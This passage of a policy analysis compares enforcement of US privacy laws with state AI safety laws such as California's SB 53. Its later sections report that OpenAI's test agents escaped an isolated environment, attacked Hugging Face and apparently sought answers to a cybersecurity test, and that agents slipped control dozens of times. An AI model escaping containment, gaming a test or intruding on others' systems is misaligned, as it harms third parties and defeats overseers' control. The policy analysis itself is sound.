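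The act defines health data to include biometric data, so it covers some of the same conduct as BIPA. A violation of it also counts as a violation of the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and injured consumers can enforce. But a plaintiff must show an injury to their business or property and recovers only the actual loss, which a court may triple up to $25,000. A worker who never received a consent form for a fingerprint clock would usually have no such injury.

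The act took effect for most companies in March 2024, and the first class action, against Amazon, came nearly 11 months later. This slow start does not prove that the injury requirement will prevent a wave of suits, because BIPA's first years in Illinois were quiet too. But the requirement does make a case over missing paperwork much less attractive to a lawyer.

Washington's legislature could not agree on private suits in a general privacy law, but it accepted them for health data. The health bill was more urgent because of abortion, and a law on one sensitive subject threatens fewer businesses than a general one. Nevada passed a similar law later in 2023 but expressly ruled out private suits.

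### Vermont's veto and second attempt

Vermont's legislature passed a comprehensive bill, H.121, in 2024 with a much narrower right to sue than Illinois's. Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* (2024) sets out its limits:

- Only people whose sensitive data was involved could sue.
- They could recover only their actual losses.
- They could sue only companies holding data on at least 100,000 consumers.
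- The company would generally have at least 45 days to correct the violation first.
- The right would expire in 2027 unless legislators renewed it.

If a large company had scanned the faces of 10,000 Vermonters without consent and caused no measurable loss, the Vermonters would have recovered nothing. In Illinois, 10,000 people in the same position could seek at least $10 million.

Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill. In his veto letter, Scott (2024) accepted that the provision allowing private suits was "narrow in its impact" but said it would make Vermont a "national outlier" and was frightening small businesses. Attorney General Charity Clark replied that the bill exempted small businesses from private suits, and suggested that they were reacting to an earlier draft with fixed damages. She also argued that without private suits, taxpayers would pay the whole cost of enforcement.

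The bill's right to sue was so limited that it would be hard to design a much weaker one, and Scott still vetoed the bill. But he also objected to its rules on children's online services and to its complexity, so he might have vetoed it even without the right to sue. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate did not.

Governor Scott of Vermont had asked for a law like Connecticut's, and on 16 June 2026 he signed one. It closely resembles the 2025 version of Connecticut's law and takes effect in January 2028. EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against it because they considered it too weak, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

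Vermont's new act (Vermont Legislature, 2026) bars private suits under the act "or any other law". Legislators evidently wanted to prevent what happened in California, where plaintiffs who could not use the CCPA turned to older laws. The attorney general must also report every year how many violation notices the office issued, how many led to enforcement action, and how often it let companies fix the problem. Those figures will make it easier to judge the office's work, although they will not include violations it never found.

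Legislators added a warning that they may consider allowing private suits if the state does not give the attorney general enough money to enforce the act. The warning has no legal force, because a legislature can always amend a law. But companies that fear private suits now have some reason to support a larger budget for the attorney general. That year Vermont also passed a law on consumer genetic tests that does let people sue. As in Washington, legislators accepted private suits more readily for one kind of sensitive data.

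Massachusetts may become the first state to allow private suits over the general rules of a comprehensive privacy law. Its House voted 146–0 on 4 June 2026 for a bill that would let people sue "large data holders" and leave cases against everyone else to the attorney general, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The Senate had already passed its own version 40–0. Six legislators have been negotiating a single text since June, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025). The bill was still pending in mid-October, when Suresh argued in *To maximize consumer protection* (2026) for keeping the private right of action.

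### Three federal privacy bills

Each major federal bill since 2022 has offered businesses preemption, which would replace state rules with one national rule. The first two offered consumer advocates a private right of action in return.

| Bill | Private suits | Illinois's BIPA | California's CCPA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Yes, after a two-year wait | Kept | Mostly replaced; data breach suits kept | Committee approved it; no vote in the full House |
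| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Yes | Replaced, but its damages kept for violations in Illinois | Mostly replaced; damages for data breaches kept | Committee cancelled its vote |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | No | Probably replaced | Replaced | Subcommittee hearing in June 2026; not enacted |

The 2022 bill came closest to passing. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. It would have let people sue for their actual losses, but not for a fixed sum per violation, and for some claims they would first have had to give the company 45 days to fix the problem. The bill would have left BIPA in force, probably in part because Jan Schakowsky of Illinois was one of its main sponsors. It would also have let California's privacy agency enforce the new federal rules.

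California Democrats still objected, and cast both of the committee's votes against the bill. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said it did not guarantee Californians the protection they already had. The full House never voted on it. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the relevant committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

Cantwell then negotiated the 2024 bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. Their draft would have replaced BIPA's rules but, unusually, would still have let people claim BIPA's damages if a company misused their biometric data in Illinois. House Republican leaders opposed the bill, partly because it allowed private suits, and civil rights groups withdrew their support when a later draft dropped its protections against discrimination. On 27 June 2024 the committee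 cancelled its vote shortly before the meeting was due to start.

House Republicans wrote the SECURE Data Act without Democrats and did not give individuals a right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it, and it would replace all state laws related to its provisions, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing on 3 June that Californians would lose the ability to ask all data brokers to delete their data with a single request, and that the bill would invalidate state wiretap laws. Invalidating those laws would greatly benefit companies being sued under California's wiretap act.

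Advocates at the hearing also objected to how little the bill would require. Companies could collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed, and could largely choose those purposes. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC called this a step back from the earlier bipartisan bills. Even some Republicans questioned whether people who click "yes" without reading have consented.

A narrower bill on children's privacy and safety has advanced further. House negotiators changed it to meet Democratic concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026), and the House then passed it. But Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that leading senators said it did too little to hold technology companies accountable. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will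 expire.

### Preemption of state AI laws

In AI, supporters of preemption at first offered little in return. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and contained no national safety rules to replace them. Senate leaders tried to make the ban more acceptable by tying it to federal broadband money, and two Republican senators negotiated a five-year version. That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

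Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote suggests, because even supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. By September, Cruz was suggesting that the ban might return in another bill, according to Andrews's *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation*.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a draft federal law to preempt state rules. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to do so.

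The order does not seem to have stopped the states. Connecticut enacted one of the broadest state AI laws in June 2026, and Minnesota's nudification ban survived its first court test that September, even though the Justice Department had sided with xAI. The threat may have discouraged other bills before they reached a vote, but that effect would be much harder to detect.

Congress has since considered offering more in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed a national AI framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The time limit would reduce the harm if the federal rules proved weak, since states could later legislate again, but three years is a long time in AI.

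On 16 October, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that the AI company Anthropic had written and circulated in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the federal government block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required people who evaluate models to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

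A safety law that requires proof of an imminent catastrophe would be hard to enforce. The government would need strong evidence before the harm occurred, and the company would hold much of it, as with secret data sales.

The White House has also sought voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, so it does not override any state law, but it could strengthen the case for preemption if companies can tell Congress that a national system already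 exists.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The election makes a simple ban on state AI laws unlikely, but it may improve the chances of a bill that combines preemption with real federal duties. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Democrats will also control the committee where Pallone attacked the SECURE Data Act's preemption clause, so a new privacy bill will probably have to offer more than that one did.

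### How much states influence Congress

States can influence federal policy by giving Congress a model to copy. The SECURE Data Act contains much of the Virginia template, including opt-outs for ordinary data, consent for sensitive data and no private suits. Its supporters praised it as an extension of nearly two dozen state laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. The resemblance is good evidence of copying, but Republicans in Congress opposed private suits before most of those laws existed, so the laws may have given them a better argument for a position they already held.

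States have had less success copying one another's laws on AI. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, and Virginia was expected to follow, but its governor vetoed the bill in 2025. Constangy adds that a group of more than 200 state legislators working on a common approach lost momentum when the organisation that convened it withdrew under pressure.

Differences between state laws also lead businesses to ask Congress for a single rule. *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026) reports that at the June 2026 hearing, the subcommittee's chair called the state laws a "confusing" patchwork, and supporters argued that a single standard would help small firms. This demand helps explain why every major privacy bill includes preemption, but it has not been strong enough to pass one. The argument weakens as states copy each other, and Byte Back tells businesses that the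 laws' consistency offers a clearer path to compliance.

A strict state law sometimes changes what companies do everywhere, without any action by Congress. The Illinois suits against Facebook and Clearview had that effect, but Sony, Google and Amazon withheld some products from the state instead. A company seems more likely to apply one state's rule nationally when treating that state's users separately would cost more than complying everywhere. These cases don't show that nationwide compliance has made federal bills stricter, and such compliance may make a federal law seem less urgent.

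Strict state laws can also provoke a backlash. The clearest case is the December 2025 executive order, which responded directly to state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name. The evidence on privacy is more mixed. Opponents of private suits could point to BIPA, but the 2022 federal bill left it in place and the 2024 bill preserved its damages. Members of Congress from Illinois and California wanted to keep their states' protections, which gave both states more influence over the federal bills than states without such laws.

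## How AI safety laws are enforced and which lessons apply

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. California and New York place their main duties on large frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they test their models for catastrophic risks and limit them, and they must report serious incidents to the state.

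Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies with the technical details while giving the government power to verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The enforcement clauses

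The California Legislature's first attempt, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), was stricter. Before training a model, developers would have had to install a way to shut it down fully. The bill would also have given the attorney general access to their safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Incident report due | Outside audits | Whistleblower protection | Right to sue over violations |
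|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations | 72 hours | Yearly | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Mainly staff who handle safety risks | Only for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 72 hours | No | None in the act | No |
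| Texas AI law | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot cure | None | No | None | No |
| Colorado AI law, as passed in 2024 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 90 days, for discrimination | No | None | No |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | The person injured | $1,000 per violation, or actual loss if greater | None | No | None | Yes |

SB 1047's fines applied only to violations that hurt someone, damaged or stole property, or threatened public safety. The Texas and Colorado laws deal with other problems. Texas forbids companies to build AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide, and gives them 60 days to fix a violation. Colorado's 2024 act concerns software that discriminates in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and legislators postponed it in 2025 while they argued over a rewrite.

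Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but adds audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

California's SB 53 lets the attorney general penalise a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (California Business and Professions Code, *§ 22757.15*, 2026). The penalty clause in New York's RAISE Act covers the same four failures. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

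California and New York both weakened enforcement as their bills advanced. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in the August 2025 version of California's SB 53. The final law has no such section, and it also lost liability provisions after industry lobbying (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). New York's original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The governor pressed for much smaller fines, and the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the result "modest".

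### What a $1 million fine deters

| | Developer earning $500 million a year | Developer earning $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million as a share of yearly revenue | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Time needed to earn $1 million | About 17.5 hours | About 10.5 minutes |
| $3 million as a share of yearly revenue | 0.6% | 0.006% |

As with the California privacy fines, deterrence depends on how much the company gains from the violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a safety test that would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost it 1% of that week's revenue. The smaller developer would save about $96,000 by skipping the test. If it expects a $1 million fine, running the test makes financial sense when the chance of being fined is above 9.6%. The larger developer would save about $9.6 million, so it would gain by skipping the test even if it were certain to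 be fined.

A penalty tied to the cost of training grows with the company. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model trained with $500 million of computing power could have brought a $50 million fine. At that amount, the larger developer's break-even chance would have been about 19%. But the fine would have required harm or a threat to the public, so skipping a test might not have triggered it.

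SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but no court has said how to count violations. A developer that omits four promised risk ratings for each of three models may have committed one violation, three or twelve. Illinois's BIPA was similarly unclear, and reducing the uncertainty took more than 15 years and an amendment.

A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could also cost it far more than the fine, because business customers might leave and people injured later could use the finding to argue that the company had been careless. These costs probably deter the largest developers more than the fine does, though nobody has measured them.

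### Harm larger than the company

Privacy violations are frequent and usually have many identifiable victims. If one Illinois employer escapes punishment, courts soon test the same rule in another case, and most companies can pay each worker's claim because it is small. But a catastrophic AI failure might happen once or never, and the damage could exceed the value of the company that caused it.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If it could remove the danger by spending $400 million a year, everyone else would benefit, but the company would spend more than it could expect to save. Higher legal damages would not change this, because the company would already be bankrupt.

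The law can avoid the problem by penalising the missing precaution instead of the disaster. In this example, if inspectors would notice the missing precaution four times in five, a yearly penalty above $500 million would make the company pay for the precaution. SB 53 penalises a company for ignoring its framework even if no one has been hurt, but the maximum penalty is a tiny fraction of $500 million. The calculation leaves out executives' own strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

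Private lawsuits are hard to use before harm occurs. The teenager in *Rosenbach* had at least lost control of his own thumbprint, but when a company skips a safety test, no particular person loses anything. Under *TransUnion*, a risk of future harm is not enough for a damages claim in federal court. State courts may allow such claims more readily, but a legislature would have to say clearly who can sue over a risk that everyone shares.

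### Published frameworks

BIPA's closest match to an AI safety framework is the policy that companies must publish on how long they keep biometric data. Outsiders can check whether a company has published such a document, but not whether it follows it. A member of the public who sued in federal court to enforce an AI safety framework would probably lack standing, as Christine Bryant did in her claim over Compass's missing policy.

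California websites often published the privacy rights the CCPA requires while continuing to track visitors who had opted out. One accusation against OpenAI also concerns a gap between what a company published and what it did. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then broke SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra mentioned the ratings.

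OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied. It had published assessments under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the older policy does not cover loss of control. Outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI assigned the ratings privately.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because the framework contained a specific promise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of the companies that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". That gives developers a reason to promise less, since a framework that says only that the company will "consider" risks is almost impossible to violate. BIPA gives companies less discretion because it sets a final deadline for destroying the data. An AI safety law could similarly set a few minimum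 tests and leave the details to the developer.

California seems to have imposed no public penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That is not unusual for a new law. Its attorney general took more than two years to bring the first public case under the CCPA, and Texas left its biometric law unused for nearly 13 years. But a large AI developer may release several generations of models while an attorney general prepares the first case.

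### Incident reports and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

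California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. For other harm to count, it generally has to come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack physically hurt nobody and apparently did far less damage than that.

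SB 1047 would have required reports of some failures that raised the risk of serious harm, even if that harm never occurred. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Near misses matter more when disasters are rare. A privacy agency can learn from thousands of broken opt-outs, but an AI regulator that hears only about catastrophes may learn nothing until one happens. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If one in 1,000 such incidents led to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 80 incidents would be about 8%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and detailed reports on small failures are one of the few ways to estimate it.

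OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would probably cover the Hugging Face attack but might not cover agents that damage only the developer's own safeguards. SB 53 already covers some of those cases, because it counts it as a critical incident when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring and its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

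Companies still have to report on themselves. If a report could lead to a lawsuit or delay a product, and failing to report risks a fine of at most $1 million, a larger developer has little financial reason to report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents outsiders from noticing what a report leaves out. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary without company names, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

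### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. This deception claim resembles the privacy cases in which General Motors and FedEx denied selling or sharing data. The state can compare a company's public statements with its internal records and need not prove that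 a catastrophe was likely.

Bonta's public nuisance claim is bolder. A public nuisance interferes with a right the whole community shares, as a polluted river does. Bonta argues that careless testing threatens any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. Nuisance law suits a danger with no identifiable victim because the state can ask a judge to stop the activity without finding an injured person to bring the case. But courts have disagreed about how far it extends to modern products. California courts used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to opioid sales.

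OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman pointed to detailed technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company has not yet defended itself in court, so Bonta's claims remain allegations.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, his office says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages about selected incidents. He alleges that OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. If he is right, even an attorney general with the power to demand documents has struggled to learn what the company knows. Privacy enforcers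 had less of this trouble with broken opt-outs, which they could test from outside.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by both, the total is $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If each person reached by a misleading statement counts as a violation instead, the total for one million people is $5 billion. As in the BIPA cases, how the court counts violations matters more than the penalty for each one. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

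California has thus turned to an older, broadly worded law because the new one was too narrow for the first large incident, much as privacy plaintiffs did when the CCPA gave them no claim. Other states have also relied on older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Julie Cohen had proposed holding executives personally liable in privacy cases.

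Kentucky also borrowed from privacy enforcement by hiring a private law firm for its suit over a chatbot, much as Texas did against Meta and Google. The firm had helped lead lawsuits over opioids and social media addiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Outside firms can give a small state the staff to fight a large developer. They may be less suited to a case about safety testing, where the state may want changed practices more than money.

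### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor could check things the published framework doesn't show, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised before release, whether managers overruled the results, and whether anyone read the alerts from its monitoring software. According to Johnson, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. An outside auditor could check whether those systems work. Regular checks may also work better than occasional fines, which did not stop large companies from ignoring browser opt-outs in California.

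Audits are better at finding broken promises than rare dangers. If a model behaves disastrously in one task out of a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A clean audit therefore shows that the company followed its procedures, but is much weaker evidence that those procedures were good enough. The developer also usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too strict. Ziosi argues that California needs stronger organisations and methods for evaluating AI models.

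Employees may notice a problem years before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against protected employees who warn the authorities that the company's activities endanger the public or break the law. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a false safety report may have to rely on California's general employment law.

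Protected employees can sue, but only for a court order and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). That may save a job, but it does not reward anyone for taking the risk, and an AI researcher with valuable company stock may have a lot to lose. A share of the penalty, like the one the federal False Claims Act offers, could help more with AI than with missing consent forms, because AI violations are harder to see and very few people know about them. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000.

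### Insurance and court orders

None of the laws in the table requires a developer to carry liability insurance. Such a requirement would make the developer pay something for a risk before it causes harm. An insurer might charge less for better safeguards and send its own inspectors, whose findings would affect the developer's premium every year. Insurance could also ensure that some money is available to victims if the developer goes bankrupt.

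Insurers set prices from past claims, and a catastrophe that has never happened has none. They may exclude it from their policies, cover only a small part of the damage, or dispute claims in court, as they did over BIPA. American law partly solves this problem for nuclear power. Each large reactor's owner must buy private insurance, and all owners must contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident anywhere in the country. Together, these cover billions of dollars in losses, and Congress decides how to handle anything larger. AI developers could share costs in the same way, which would give each a reason to worry about careless competitors.

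Court orders can affect even a company that could easily pay a fine. CalPrivacy stopped Filson's data sales until the company met certain conditions. Similarly, a judge could forbid a developer to resume a dangerous kind of test until an independent expert had checked that its test environment was isolated. For a company earning $50 billion a year, a week's suspension could cost far more than any fine under SB 53.

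Timing is the main weakness. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for privacy enforcement, but the attack lasted less than three days. Some AI harms also cannot be reversed. General Motors could ask two data brokers to delete the data it had sold them, but if a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, a court cannot retrieve the copies. Orders of this kind would work best before release, as conditions on training and testing. If courts could act only on proof of imminent catastrophe, as Anthropic's draft federal bill would require, they might have no time to use such orders.

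### The argument over private suits

People hurt by a chatbot can already sue under ordinary law. In November 2025 two advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and Sam Altman on behalf of teenagers and adults. The claims include wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The dispute is over whether AI statutes should also let people sue companies for violating them.

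Since January 2026, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has required companies that offer chatbots as friends or partners to maintain a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. Requiring an injury should prevent suits over paperwork violations alone, like those that followed *Rosenbach*.

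But California repeated one of Illinois's mistakes by not specifying how to count repeated violations. If a company fails to give a teenager one required reminder every day for a year, it may have committed one violation or 365, so it could owe that user $1,000 or $365,000. Legislators could have avoided the question by limiting each person to one award for the same repeated failure, as Illinois did in 2024.

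The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, and others oppose private lawsuits over AI. The general objections are the same ones critics raised against BIPA, such as conflicting rulings and settlements of weak claims. In AI safety cases, a jury deciding one case may also be a poor judge of whether a test for biological weapons was adequate, and a company that expects lawsuits may put less in writing.

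Consumer and safety groups that support private suits distrust a system with only one enforcer. If a future California attorney general ignores SB 53, nobody else can seek the law's penalties. Lawsuits also uncover internal documents, which could matter a great deal in AI, where the state complains that it cannot get a full account of what happened.

The case for private suits is strongest for harms like those in the chatbot suits, where many victims know that something has happened to them, and weaker for catastrophic risks. Private suits in Illinois reached thousands of employers that a state office would never have visited, but only a few companies develop frontier models, and an attorney general can watch all of them with a small expert staff. People outside those companies usually do not know whether a safety test took place, so it might be better to let employees, who do know, sue on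 the state's behalf, as Ormerod has proposed for privacy.

Some organisations will have standing to sue before any catastrophe. Hugging Face, for example, suffered an intrusion and could plausibly sue under ordinary law for its costs. Such a suit would bring out evidence about a near miss, although a company that depends on AI developers for business may prefer to settle privately.

### Free-speech challenges to safety disclosures

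A developer could also challenge the duty to publish a framework, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells, but much stricter when a law requires it to give its opinion on a disputed subject.

The Ninth Circuit has twice taken the stricter view of California technology laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that the state probably could not require social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it objected to a law requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise requires it to give an opinion on whether its product might cause a disaster.

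California would have good answers. Both earlier laws required companies to judge lawful speech, and the judge who struck down the state's election deepfake law also objected that it restricted speech based on its content. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a report that agents broke into another company's servers is a statement of fact. The state could also point out that several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so the duty is harder to call an intolerable burden. A risk assessment contains more judgement than an incident report, which makes it more open to challenge, and a court might treat the two differently.

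In December 2025 xAI sued over a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less vulnerable to that complaint because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. But outsiders can't check what a company removes, so the law depends more on the attorney general to demand the full version as companies remove more.
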